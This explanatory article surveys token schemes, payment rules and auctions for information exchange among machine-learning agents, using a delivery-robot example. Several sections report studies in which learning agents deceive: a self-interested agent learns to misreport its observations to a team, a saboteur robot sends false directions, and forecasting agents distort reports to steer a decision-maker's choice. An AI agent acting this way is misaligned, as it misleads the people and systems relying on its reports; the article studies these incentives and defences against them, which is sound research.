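# Token-based incentive schemes for information exchange among machine-learning agents

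## What is a token scheme for exchanging information, and what problem does it address?

A token scheme for exchanging information is a set of rules under which machine-learning agents earn tokens, a unit of account, by giving one another information and spend them to receive it. The information may be a message about the surroundings, a prediction, or the output of a model. Some schemes also require an agent to put down a deposit before it sends anything, which it loses if the information turns out to be bad. Researchers have tried most versions only in simulation, but public markets also exist. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven platforms that trade data or models and handle payment through a blockchain.

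Token schemes address a problem that arises when agents have different owners. When one designer trains every agent towards a shared goal, nobody needs to pay for a message, because useful information raises the reward they all share. That arrangement is becoming less typical. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that link software agents and physical robots belonging to different organisations. An agent may gain nothing by helping a competitor's agent and may even benefit from misleading it.

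### One round of trade between delivery robots

At each step, a learning agent receives an observation, which is the part of the world that its sensors or inputs give it at that moment. It then takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability π(a | o) to each action a after observation o. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard description for groups of agents that each see only their own surroundings.

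In this setting, a message is an extra input that one agent sends to another. The receiving agent adds it to its own observation and may act differently as a result. Calling an agent "self-interested" means only that its training rewards it solely for its own results.

Now suppose that several firms run delivery robots in the same town. A red robot has just turned back from Mill Lane, where a fallen tree blocks the road. A blue robot from a rival firm is about to choose between Mill Lane and the longer ring road. One round of a simple scheme could go like this (the amounts are invented):

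1. Deposit. The red robot places 10 tokens in a shared account that it cannot touch until the round ends.
2. Message. It reports to the blue robot that Mill Lane is impassable.
3. Payment. The blue robot transfers 2 tokens to the red one. Some schemes put this step before the message, and others delay it until the result is known.
4. Check. A rule compares the report with later evidence, such as what the next robots to pass Mill Lane observe.
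5. Return or loss. If the evidence agrees, the red robot gets its 10 tokens back and ends the round 2 ahead. If the evidence contradicts the report, it loses the deposit and ends the round 8 behind.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. If a road crew clears the tree before the next robot arrives, an honest report looks false. A false report may also go undetected, in which case the red robot keeps the 2 tokens and perhaps has Mill Lane to itself. Whether the threat of losing 10 tokens deters lying depends on how often each error occurs and how much a lie is worth.

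*A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated market close to this example. Its 25 robots carried items from a "food" site to a "nest" without satellite positioning. Each robot stored the direction of both sites, but its estimate drifted as it moved, so it did better by buying fresher directions from nearby robots. The system paid a reward for each delivered item, half to the robot that carried it and half to the robots that had sold directions to that robot on that trip. A seller's share grew with the number of other sellers whose directions were within 30 degrees of its own.

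In the version with deposits, each seller also deposited 0.04 tokens per sale, and the system shared out the pooled deposits along with the reward. A robot whose directions disagreed with everyone else's got back less than it had put in, without anyone having to judge whether it was dishonest.

The check on sellers in this market is whether other sellers agree with them, which works only while most sellers are honest. Within that limit, the results are fairly encouraging. In a swarm of 25 robots that trusted every message, one saboteur sending directions rotated by 90 degrees halved the number of items the others collected, and it collected more than their average. Robots that waited for a second robot to confirm a direction withstood this attack without any payments, though they worked more slowly. Adding the market to these robots brought no visible improvement against one saboteur, but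 it significantly raised the swarm's output against three. The saboteurs still grew slightly richer over time, because they earned more from carrying items than they lost by lying.

### Why information is hard to trade

News of a blocked road is harder to sell than a parcel. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives several reasons why training data for machine learning is hard to sell, and these reasons also apply to messages.

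Once the blue robot knows about the tree, it can tell ten others at almost no cost, and the red robot's firm earns no more tokens. Sellers of music can rely on copyright, but Allen and colleagues point out that it is much harder to decide whether two similar datasets are functionally the same than whether two recordings are the same song. A reworded warning about Mill Lane is even harder to trace. Free copying also causes problems for the usual auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes sense for one painting or one advertising slot. But a seller of information could serve every bidder at once, and would have to limit the number of copies artificially to make the auction work.

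The value of a message also depends on what the receiver already has, which is why Agarwal and colleagues call it combinatorial. A second report of the same fallen tree adds little if the blue robot believes the first, but more if it doubts it. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that the value of data to one user can also change when others hold the same data, and lists this among the properties that set data apart. For example, directions to the ring road become less useful if every robot in town has them, because the ring road fills up.

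Buyers also value the same information differently. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a 10% improvement in prediction accuracy, which has a very different value for a hedge fund than for a logistics company. Similarly, the news about Mill Lane is worth a good deal to a robot carrying hot food and nothing to one heading the other way. Buyers also cannot judge a message without seeing it, and once the blue robot has read the message, it no longer needs to buy it. Data markets usually address this by offering a free sample, but Allen and colleagues note that a sample of data is useful in itself, whereas learning that a used car runs well is useful only to someone who buys the car.

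All of this would be true even if every sender were honest. A sender that competes with the receiver has a further reason to distort its reports, and experiments from 2020 measured how much damage that can do.

### The 2020 experiments on adversarial communication

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent trained only on its own reward would learn to send false messages without being told to. In their small grid worlds, agents could communicate when close enough. Each agent turned its observation into a list of numbers and passed it to its neighbours, whose networks combined the lists before choosing a move.

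There were three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents earned a point for each cell no agent had visited before. The split coverage task was similar, but only cells in the right half of the map counted. In the path planning task, 16 agents in a warehouse-like grid earned a point for every step spent at their assigned goals, and no two could occupy the same cell.

The researchers first trained a fully cooperative team, including its messages. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent, holding the rest of the team fixed. They did this once with the agent's messages switched on and once with them off. Finally, they let the team resume training with the self-interested agent present. The table gives the average return per agent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the team and the second is for the self-interested agent.

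| Task | All cooperative | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sending messages | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Most of the harm came through the messages. In path planning, a self-interested agent barely affected the team when it was silent, but cut the team's return by about 69% from its cooperative level when it communicated. Communicating more than doubled the agent's own return in every task. In all three tasks, the team also did worse with one hostile sender than a cooperative team without communication, which scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4. In split coverage, however, the gap is small compared with the variation between episodes.

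To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they saw, but the self-interested agent misreported which cells it had covered and, in path planning, its goal. In a control where a wall separated the self-interested agent from the cells the team was covering, it had nothing to compete for, and switching its messages on or off made no difference. The false messages came from the competition for cells, and the reward included no term for deception.

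Retraining restored roughly 70% of the team's lost return in coverage and about 90% in the other two tasks. The self-interested agent finished below the level it had reached without communication. The paper describes the recovered team as on a par with the original, which slightly overstates the recovery in coverage (60.8 against 67.1).

Two features of the set-up limit what one can infer from it about a market. The self-interested agent's update rule ran through its teammates' fixed networks, so training had direct access to how each change in a message would shift their actions. A rival firm's robot would rarely have that access. The team also had the chance to retrain against one known adversary, which robots from firms that come and go rarely have. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work.

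Later research has mostly tried to make the receiver better at withstanding malicious messages. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) notes that coordination breaks down quickly as these messages spread through a group. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the defences developed since then. One estimates the probability that each partner is truthful, another uses many random subsets of the incoming messages, and a third detects anomalous messages and tries to reconstruct the originals.

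Ma and colleagues also address a different weakness, which is that a group of agents can depend heavily on a few channels. In one widely used method, 30% of the channels between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication, so losing a few could make the whole group fail. Ma and colleagues trained an adversary to close the most important channels and then retrained the agents against it. The resulting policies were between 48% and 99% more robust against a learned attack than those from rival training methods, depending on the task and the communication method. However, the adversary only blocks messages and never sends false ones, so the result is little evidence of how the policies would cope with lies. Token schemes try to change the sender's incentives, which all of these defences leave unchanged.

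### Tokens, ledgers and stakes

The word "token" has two unrelated meanings in this field, but here it always means a kind of money, a unit of account that agents earn, hold and spend. It may be a number in an experimenter's program or a cryptocurrency that people trade for dollars. Van Calck and colleagues could set the size of their reward arbitrarily, so they reported each robot's share of the total wealth instead of an amount. According to Allen and colleagues, real payments between software agents are overwhelmingly made in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the US dollar by their issuers, because the prices of other cryptocurrencies move too much.

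A text token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Text tokens measure computing work, and companies that run language models commonly charge by them. If the delivery robots ran on language models, the warning about Mill Lane might be 12 text tokens long and sell for 2 tokens. The blue robot would pay the red one 2 tokens, and the blue robot's owner would also bear the cost of reading the 12 text tokens, whether or not the warning was true.

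The ledger is the record of who holds and owes what. The 10 tokens that the red robot deposited are its stake, which in some systems also gives the depositor voting power. Slashing means taking away some or all of a stake after a judgement that its owner broke a rule. The robot deposits its stake in advance because a bad reputation forms only after the harm and, as Allen and colleagues note, is hard to attach to an anonymous operator. Tokens already deposited can cover part of the loss even if the robot never comes back.

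Nothing so far requires a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers copy and update under common rules so that no single party controls it. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, can hold deposits and pay them out automatically. An ordinary database run by the town council could do the same for the delivery firms, provided they all trusted the council. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, has published much the same test, asking whether there is anything wrong with a central party keeping the authoritative record. If one of the firms kept it, its rivals might well object. Huang and colleagues similarly say that a replicated ledger is worth its overhead when several operators share a system and no single party has everyone's trust.

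There is little evidence on whether a blockchain adds value. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020) found in simulations that smart contracts reduced the influence of faulty robots and stopped one party from posing as many, but it compared the contracts with other decentralised methods, not with a trusted operator. Van Calck and colleagues ran their market on a database built to imitate a blockchain, and its payment rules worked there. Allen and colleagues find it unclear what decentralisation changes in existing data and model markets beyond how payments are handled.

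A blockchain also doesn't establish whether a message was true. The design of Huang and colleagues prevents anyone from quietly altering what participants submitted, but it assumes that the observations are authentic and that the training coordinator is honest. A blockchain could prove that the red robot reported a tree on Mill Lane at noon, but someone would still have to check whether the tree was there.

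## How much is one more message worth?

Suppose for now that every sender is honest. The blue robot still needs to know how many tokens the news about Mill Lane is worth, and if several robots have reported on the road, someone has to divide the payment among them.

The usual measure starts from the decision that the receiver has to make. A message is worth the expected payoff of the best decision with the message, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use the word "signal" for any observation that bears on the unknown state of the world, and write the expected payoff with a signal A as

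V(A) = E[ max_d E[ u(d, e) | A = a ] ]

Here e is the true state, d is a possible decision, and u(d, e) is the payoff from making decision d in state e. For each content a that the message might have, the receiver picks the decision with the highest expected payoff, and the outer average is taken over those possible contents. The result doesn't depend on what the message turns out to contain, so a buyer who has to pay before reading can use it.

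In a numerical version of the Mill Lane example, the road is equally likely to be open or blocked, and the blue robot earns 1 for choosing the right route and 0 for the wrong one. Without a report, the robot chooses correctly half the time. Each report it can buy is right 80% of the time, and the errors in different reports are independent.

- With one report, the robot follows it and is right with probability 0.80. The report is worth 0.30.
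- Two reports are both right with probability 0.64. They disagree with probability 0.32, and then the robot can only guess. It is right with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so the second report adds 0.
- With three reports, it follows the majority and is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The third report adds 0.096.

The second report is worthless here because it never leads to a better choice. If it agrees with the first, the robot would have gone that way anyway, and if it disagrees, the evidence cancels out. It becomes useful only when a third report can break the tie.

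Chen and Waggoner call signals substitutes if each is worth less when the receiver already has more of the others, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a cloudy sky and a barometer reading are substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither is much use alone. The three road reports are neither, since their values fall from 0.30 to 0 and then rise to 0.096.

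When reports are useful only in combination, a robot on a budget that buys them one at a time and stops when the next one adds nothing will stop after one. Chen and Waggoner prove that when signals are substitutes, fast algorithms can choose a set within the budget that achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. For signals in general, an algorithm needs an exponential number of checks to guarantee any fraction of that value.

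By this measure a message can't have negative value, because a receiver that knows how reliable the message is can always ignore it. Trained networks don't always ignore unreliable messages, as the 2020 experiments with a hostile sender showed.

### Dividing the payment among several senders

An obvious rule, the leave-one-out payment, pays each sender the total value with its information minus the total value without it. Removing any one of the three road reports lowers the robot's chance of being right from 0.896 to 0.80, so each sender gets 0.096. The three senders get 0.288 in total, although their reports together are worth 0.396.

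The Shapley value instead averages a sender's marginal contribution over every order in which the senders could join. Each road report is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its Shapley value is (0.30 + 0 + 0.096)/3 = 0.132. The three payments add up to 0.396.

Two other cases show how far the rules can diverge. In one, two robots sell identical reports, each right 80% of the time. In the other, each robot holds one random bit and the state is their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match). The receiver can only guess the state from one bit but can work it out from both.

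| Case | Total value | Leave-one-out payment, each | Leave-one-out payment, total | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent signals | 0.396 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.132 |
| Two identical signals | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Two bits useful only together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Leave-one-out payment gives each sender a good incentive, because a sender can't affect what the others' information is worth without it and so can raise its payment only by raising the total. VCG payments in auctions use the same calculation, and the original design of Bittensor, a public network that pays for model outputs, approximates it with a pruning score. But the payments may not add up to what the information is worth. When the two robots' reports are identical, neither robot earns anything, so neither has a reason to send a report if sending one costs even a little. In the two-bit example,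 an operator would pay 1.0 for information worth 0.5.

The Shapley value always distributes exactly the total, but it takes a great deal of computing. Its formula for sender i, with n senders in all, is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where v is the value of a group's combined information and the sum runs over every group C of the other senders. Three senders form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 form about a million and 30 more than a billion. When the value of a group is the performance of a trained team, each of those numbers may take many simulated episodes to estimate. Averaging over a random sample of joining orders is much cheaper, at the price of some error.

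Copying is a more serious problem, because it changes how the payment is divided. Agarwal and colleagues describe two sellers with identical data, who each get half of the total. If seller A posts a second copy under another name, A's share rises to two thirds and B's falls to one third, although the copy improves nobody's predictions. For the identical road reports, A would get 0.20 and B 0.10, and with nine accounts A would get 0.27 of the 0.30.

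*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes changing the weights in the formula. One alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives every group C the same weight. With two identical reports, it pays each seller 0.15, the same as the Shapley value. If A then posts one copy, each of the three accounts gets 0.075, so A still collects 0.15. A third account would lower A's total. However, B's payment has halved, so a seller can still hurt a rival by copying, at no cost if accounts are free. The paper also gives a version of the Shapley value with reduced weights, which resists copying but may distribute less than the total. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps the Shapley formula but applies it to one measure of value when choosing training data and to other measures when calculating payments.

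### Paying for changes to a shared forecast

To use any of these rules, the operator has to know what each combination of messages is worth. A market scoring rule needs only a forecast that everyone can see and, later, the actual outcome. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes how it works. The operator publishes a starting forecast. Agents then come one at a time, and each may replace the current forecast with its own. Once the outcome is known, each agent collects the score of its own forecast and pays the score of the one it replaced. In the logarithmic version, an agent that moved the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′ receives

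b × ln(p′ / p)

where b is a number of tokens that the operator chooses. The payment is negative if the agent moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

Suppose the shared forecast is the probability that Mill Lane is blocked, starting at 0.5. A robot with an 80% reliable report that the road is blocked moves it to 0.8. A second robot then adds an independent, equally reliable report that the road is blocked. This multiplies the odds by 4, from 4:1 to 16:1, and raises the probability to 0.941.

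| Change in the forecast | Payment if the road is blocked | Payment if the road is open |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.470 b | −0.92 b |
| From 0.8 to 0.941 | 0.162 b | −1.22 b |
| Total | 0.632 b | −2.14 b |

The total depends only on where the forecast started and ended, because each agent's new forecast is the next agent's old one and the steps in between cancel:

b ln(p₁/p₀) + b ln(p₂/p₁) + … + b ln(p_T/p_{T−1}) = b ln(p_T/p₀)

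The operator therefore pays most when the final forecast gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives this maximum as b ln m for m outcomes that were equally likely at the start. For a road that is either open or blocked, it is 0.693 b, regardless of how many robots take part.

Under this rule, an agent that copies the current forecast leaves it unchanged and earns b ln 1 = 0. An agent that splits one change between two accounts earns the same total as it would with one. The drawback is that payment depends on the order of reports. If two robots have identical reports, the one that reports first collects the whole payment.

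Agents can lose tokens, so the operator has to make sure they can cover their losses. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proposes a version for agents with limited funds. Each agent deposits its budget in advance and reports both its budget and its belief. An agent does best by reporting both truthfully, and it still can't gain by splitting a trade among several identities.

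The payments also aren't proportional to what each report is worth to the blue robot. Averaged over all possible reports, the three senders' payments would be about 0.193 b, 0.126 b and 0.092 b, whereas their reports added 0.30, 0 and 0.096 to the robot's payoff. The logarithmic rule rewards greater certainty even when the decision stays the same. Chen and Waggoner prove that an operator can design a scoring rule to match any decision problem exactly, but for the choice of road such a rule would pay the second sender nothing on average. That sender would then have no reason to report, and without its report there would be no tie for the third report to break.

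Setting b is a matter of judgement. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that b should reflect how important the question is, and that an operator might lower it once key information becomes public anyway. It also points out that the operator alone pays for a forecast that everyone can then use, which is the free-copying problem again.

### When honest reporting is optimal

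An agent that believes the road is blocked with probability q expects its own forecast p′ to score b [q ln p′ + (1 − q) ln(1 − p′)]. This expected score is highest at p′ = q, and the agent has no control over the forecast it replaces. As Chen and Pennock explain, honest reporting is therefore best for an agent that takes part only once and is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payment. The agent also has to draw the right conclusions from the current forecast. According to *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020), this is easy when signals are independent given the outcome, as the road reports are, because the agent can treat the current forecast as its starting belief and update on its own signal.

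The argument assumes that the agent gains nothing from misleading others. Suppose the red robot thinks there is only a 20% chance that Mill Lane is blocked, but reports 80% to keep its rivals away. The lie costs it 0.83 b on average, so the robot profits from lying if an empty road is worth more than that to it. The operator can make lying more expensive by raising b, but its own maximum loss rises in proportion.

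Agents that can report more than once have another reason to lie. They may profit by pushing the forecast the wrong way, letting others build on the mistake, and correcting it later. Whether this works depends on how the agents' signals combine. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) notes that under the logarithmic rule, if signals are independent given the outcome, honest reporting is an equilibrium even for agents that plan ahead. That is, no agent gains by doing otherwise while the others report honestly.

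Chen and Waggoner show why with a small example. One agent reports first and last, and another reports once in between. The final forecast includes both signals, so the total payment is fixed on average, and the first agent gets whatever the second doesn't. The first agent therefore earns the most when the second agent's signal is worth as little as possible at the time the second agent reports.

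When two robots each hold one of the 80% road reports, a robot expects to earn 0.193 b if it reveals its report first, but only 0.126 b if the other has already revealed, so revealing early is better.

The reverse is true for complements. If each of the two bits in the earlier example is 1 with probability 0.6, a robot's own bit shifts its forecast slightly. The first robot to reveal its bit expects to earn about 0.02 b, while the second, which then knows both bits, expects 0.67 b, so each would rather go last.

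Chen and Waggoner prove general versions of both results. If signals are substitutes in a strong sense that also covers partial disclosure, agents reveal them as early as possible in every equilibrium, and if they are complements in the same sense, agents hold them back as long as possible. Both results assume that an honest report lets others work out the signal behind it. An operator can't always remove the incentive to wait by changing the scoring rule, because some sets of signals are not substitutes under any non-trivial rule.

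With perfectly balanced bits, the market fails because each robot's honest forecast is 0.5 whatever its bit is. The market's forecast never moves, so nobody learns or earns anything, even though the two bits together would determine the answer. Payment by Shapley value would have been 0.25 for each bit.

Even when theory predicts success, agents have to infer what others know from their forecasts. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. In each market, three agents with private signals took turns trading under the logarithmic rule on a yes-or-no question that their combined signals would settle. Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, using four arrangements of increasing difficulty. Theory predicts that rational agents would bring the price close to the truth in all four.

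In the two easier arrangements, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1. The median fell to 0.73 in the third and to 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than chance. The average was much worse than the median, mainly because some markets ended up far from the truth.

The hardest arrangement is a version of an old logic puzzle. The answer is Yes if exactly two of three signals are positive, and each agent sees only the other two agents' signals. All three are positive, so the answer is No. The first agent sees two positives but doesn't know its own signal, so it reports 0.5, and the second does the same. The third should reason that if its signal were negative, the second agent would have used the first agent's 0.5 to work out that the answer was Yes, and would have moved the price to 1. Since the price stayed at 0.5, the third agent's signal must be positive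 and the answer No. The models mostly failed to make this inference.

Letting the agents post public comments made no significant difference, and in 99% of the markets their comments were on average shorter than their private reasoning and differed from it in content. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with the leading models of the time, which were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier arrangements but no better in the hardest, where prices were now near 0.5 instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer. Models have improved since then, so the exact limit may have changed. But the experiment shows that a sound payment rule isn't enough if the agents can't interpret one another's reports.

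### Learning to report in a decision market

So far, the forecasts haven't affected the events they predict. But if the blue robot uses forecasts for both roads to choose one, it will only find out what happened on the road it took. *Decision Markets Implementations* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who asks specialists about two treatments but can observe the result of only one. If the doctor pays only for forecasts about the chosen treatment, a specialist can profit by steering the choice towards the treatment they expect to score best on.

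Economists have a remedy, which is to choose at random, with every action having some chance of selection, and to divide each score by the probability of the action that was chosen. If action A has probability Φ_A and the forecast for it would earn a score S_A, the expected payment is

Σ_A Φ_A × (S_A / Φ_A) = Σ_A S_A

The probabilities cancel, so an agent can't raise its expected payment by influencing the choice. But the decision-maker must sometimes take the action that looks worse. It can make this rare, but Wang points out that its worst possible loss grows with the inverse of the smallest probability it assigns to any action. If an action has a 10% chance of being chosen, any score for it is multiplied by ten.

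Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested whether agents can learn to report honestly from these payments alone. In a contextual bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly gets some information about the options, picks one, and sees the reward for that one only. In their simulations, the options were two urns. Two thirds of the balls in a "red" urn were red, compared with one third in a "blue" urn. The decision-maker wanted to pick a red urn but didn't know which type either was.

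In each round, every agent drew one ball from one of the urns, looked at its colour and put it back. The agents then took turns to revise a shared forecast for both urns. The decision-maker chose the urn with the higher final forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It paid each agent the logarithmic score for its revision, divided by the probability of choosing that urn. Agents started with random rules for making a new forecast from the ball's colour and the previous forecast, and adjusted these rules step by step to increase their payments.

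Wang and Pfeiffer ran this with 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents and compared each group with a single learner that saw all the balls. In both arrangements, the error in the final forecasts fell close to zero and the decision-maker earned very similar rewards. Those rewards were lower than those of a decision-maker that always picked the better urn using the correct probabilities, because 10% of choices went to the other urn.

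As the number of balls grew, the single learner needed more training to reach a given accuracy, but the groups did not. Wang and Pfeiffer say this is because the single learner was slow to learn how much weight to give the starting forecast, which matters less when there are many balls. Each agent in a group had only one ball to interpret, however many balls there were in total.

The task suited the method well. Each agent reported once per round, so it could not mislead the others and correct them later. The draws were also independent, so the correct way to combine them was to add up their evidence on a logarithmic scale, which the agents' rules could represent exactly. The result could be quite different with overlapping signals, or with neural networks that have to learn what a message means.

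Wang and Pfeiffer then let the decision-maker always choose the urn with the higher forecast, which removes the protection against manipulation. They first tried this with a single agent, which still learned to report accurately in most runs. In some runs, however, after drawing a red ball from urn 1, it learned to lower its forecast for urn 2, which it knew nothing about, so that the decision-maker would choose urn 1, where it could earn more from what it knew.

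The same trick would have gained an agent tokens after a blue ball, but no agent learned it. A blue ball lowers the forecast for its own urn, so the agent would have to push the other forecast down much further to change the choice, and smaller distortions only lose it tokens. The honest runs are therefore weak evidence that always choosing the favourite is safe. These agents could improve only in small steps, and a better optimiser might find lies they missed.

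With three agents, the first learned to exaggerate its forecasts for both urns. This probably increased its earnings because the decision-maker chooses the urn favoured by the combined evidence, which is red more often than the first agent's single ball would suggest. The other two learned to correct the exaggeration, so the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the 90/10 rule. But the first agent collected a much larger share of the payments, whereas under the 90/10 rule the three had earned similar amounts.

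In later work, Wang looks for a way to avoid random choices without rewarding manipulation. The agents predict the decision-maker's own observation, which is correlated with the outcome of an action, instead of the outcome itself. The decision-maker can score that prediction whichever action it takes, so the agents gain nothing by influencing the choice. In another version, a decision-maker with no observation of its own scores the agents against one another's reports. In simulations with three agents, these methods performed as well as a calculation with access to all the information.

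## What happens when agents must bid for the right to speak or act?

The payment rules described so far reward agents for sending useful information. Some recent systems instead charge agents for speaking. When one language-model agent broadcasts a message, all the others have to read it, and somebody pays for every text token they read. A sender that bears none of this cost has little reason to hold back a message that adds little. An auction makes senders compete for a limited amount of text. It also works for agents competing to take the next step in a task.

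### How DALA auctions the right to speak

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, built an auction of this kind and called it DALA, short for Dynamic Auction-based Language Agent. Several agents work on a question together, with the necessary facts split among them so that no agent can answer alone. Each round has six steps:

1. Draft. A small network gives each word of the question a weight for its importance. The agent's language model reads the question with these weights and drafts a message.
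2. Valuation. Another network predicts the total reward the team will go on to earn if the agent broadcasts this draft.
3. Bid. The program compares the prediction with those for the other drafts and divides by length (the formula is below).
4. Shortening. Depending on the size of its bid, the agent sends the full message, a summary or only keywords. If the bid is zero, it stays silent.
5. Selection. The auctioneer chooses the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within the round's length budget.
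6. Payment. Each winner is charged for the loss its presence causes to the other bidders.

The bid in step 3 is based on the draft's value per text token,

ρ = [(v − v̄) / (σ + ε)] × (1 / L)

where v is the predicted value of the draft, v̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions for all drafts in that round, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and L is the draft's length in text tokens. The agent bids ρ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the length budget, the program takes the text tokens left for the whole task and divides them evenly among the remaining rounds, up to a fixed cap.

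Suppose that three agents bid in a round with a budget of 100 text tokens.

| Agent | Bid | Length | Outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | loses | 0 |
| B | 4 | 50 | wins | 2 |
| C | 3 | 50 | wins | 1 |

A has the highest bid, 5, but its message leaves no room for either of the others. B bids 4 and C bids 3, and their messages fit together exactly, so they win with a total of 7. Without B, A would win with its bid of 5. With B present, the only other winner is C, whose bid is 3. B's presence therefore reduces the total of the others' winning bids by 5 − 3 = 2, and B pays 2. By the same calculation, C pays 5 − 4 = 1.

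This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. With one item for sale, the VCG auction is a second-price auction. In an ordinary VCG auction, bidders do best by bidding what winning is worth to them. If winning is worth 4 to B, B gains 4 − 2 = 2 by bidding 4. Any other bid above 2 also wins and costs B the same 2 tokens, while a bid below 2 loses. If winning were worth only 1 to B, bidding 1 would lose the auction and save B from paying 2 tokens for something worth 1.

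During training, agent i receives the reward

rᵢ = α × Δ − β × pᵢ

where Δ is the team's progress on the task in that round, pᵢ is the agent's VCG payment (zero if it lost), and α and β set the weight of each. Fan and colleagues train the agents on this reward with a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one update can change a policy. They train the valuation network separately, to match the returns the team actually obtained.

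### Does DALA make truthful bidding optimal?

Fan and colleagues state that the VCG payment makes truthful bidding each agent's best strategy whatever the others do. The theorem behind that claim relies on three assumptions that DALA does not meet: each bidder cares only about its own gain from winning, chooses its own bid, and pays in something it values.

The most important difference is that DALA's agents share the team's progress, so an agent benefits when another agent's message wins. Suppose that the bids in the example measure each message's true contribution to the task, and set α and β to 1. If B speaks, the team gains 7 and B pays 2, leaving B with 5. If B stays silent, A's message wins, the team gains 5 and B pays nothing, which again leaves B with 5. B therefore has no reason to speak, although the team gains 2 less if it stays silent. If β were 1.5, B would get only 4 by speaking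 and would do better to stay silent.

The agents also don't really choose their bids, because the program calculates them from the valuation network's predictions. If those predictions are accurate, it is mainly because the researchers trained the network to match actual returns. The calculation breaks the VCG theorem's condition that a winner's own bid must not affect what it pays. Suppose three drafts have predicted values of 10, 8 and 3. The mean is 7, so the drafts valued at 10 and 8 both enter the auction. If the top prediction rose to 16, the mean would rise to 9 and the draft valued at 8 would drop out. An agent that overstated its value could remove its only rival this way and pay nothing.

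Subtracting the mean also makes entry to the auction depend on whether a draft is better than that round's average, not on whether it would help the team. Weaker drafts are excluded even when every draft is useful, and the least bad draft can still win when all are useless. With only two agents, exactly one bids in each round unless their predictions are equal.

The payment is only a penalty during training, and nobody receives it. Agents hold no balance, so a large payment in one round doesn't limit what an agent can bid in the next, but winners do use up the team's shared length budget. Fan and colleagues fix the bidding rule after training, and the payment then has no further effect on what agents do.

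Even when bids are accurate, an auction that maximizes the sum of value per text token can select the wrong messages. Suppose the budget is 60 text tokens, one message is worth 20 and has length 10, and another is worth 60 and has length 60. Only one fits. Their values per text token are 2 and 1, so the auction chooses the message worth 20 and leaves 50 text tokens unused. The budget already limits length, so dividing bids by length penalizes long messages twice. To get the most value from a fixed budget, the auctioneer should choose the messages with the highest total value that fit within it.

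### DALA's results

Fan and colleagues tested DALA with GPT-4 (the November 2023 preview) on seven benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, HumanEval tests programming, and the other five contain mathematics problems. For benchmarks without a training set, they trained on 2% of the questions and tested on the rest.

The table compares DALA with four ways of prompting a single model and four multi-agent methods, by percentage of correct answers. The single-model methods are plain prompting, two kinds of step-by-step reasoning, and self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. The multi-agent methods are PHP, LLM-Debate, DyLAN, and AgentPrune-R, which removes some communication links between agents.

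| Benchmark | One model, plain prompting | Best competing method | DALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.14 | 83.94 (AgentPrune-R) | 84.32 |
| MultiArith | 93.15 | 96.88 (self-consistency) | 97.87 |
| GSM8K | 85.40 | 95.83 (AgentPrune-R) | 96.18 |
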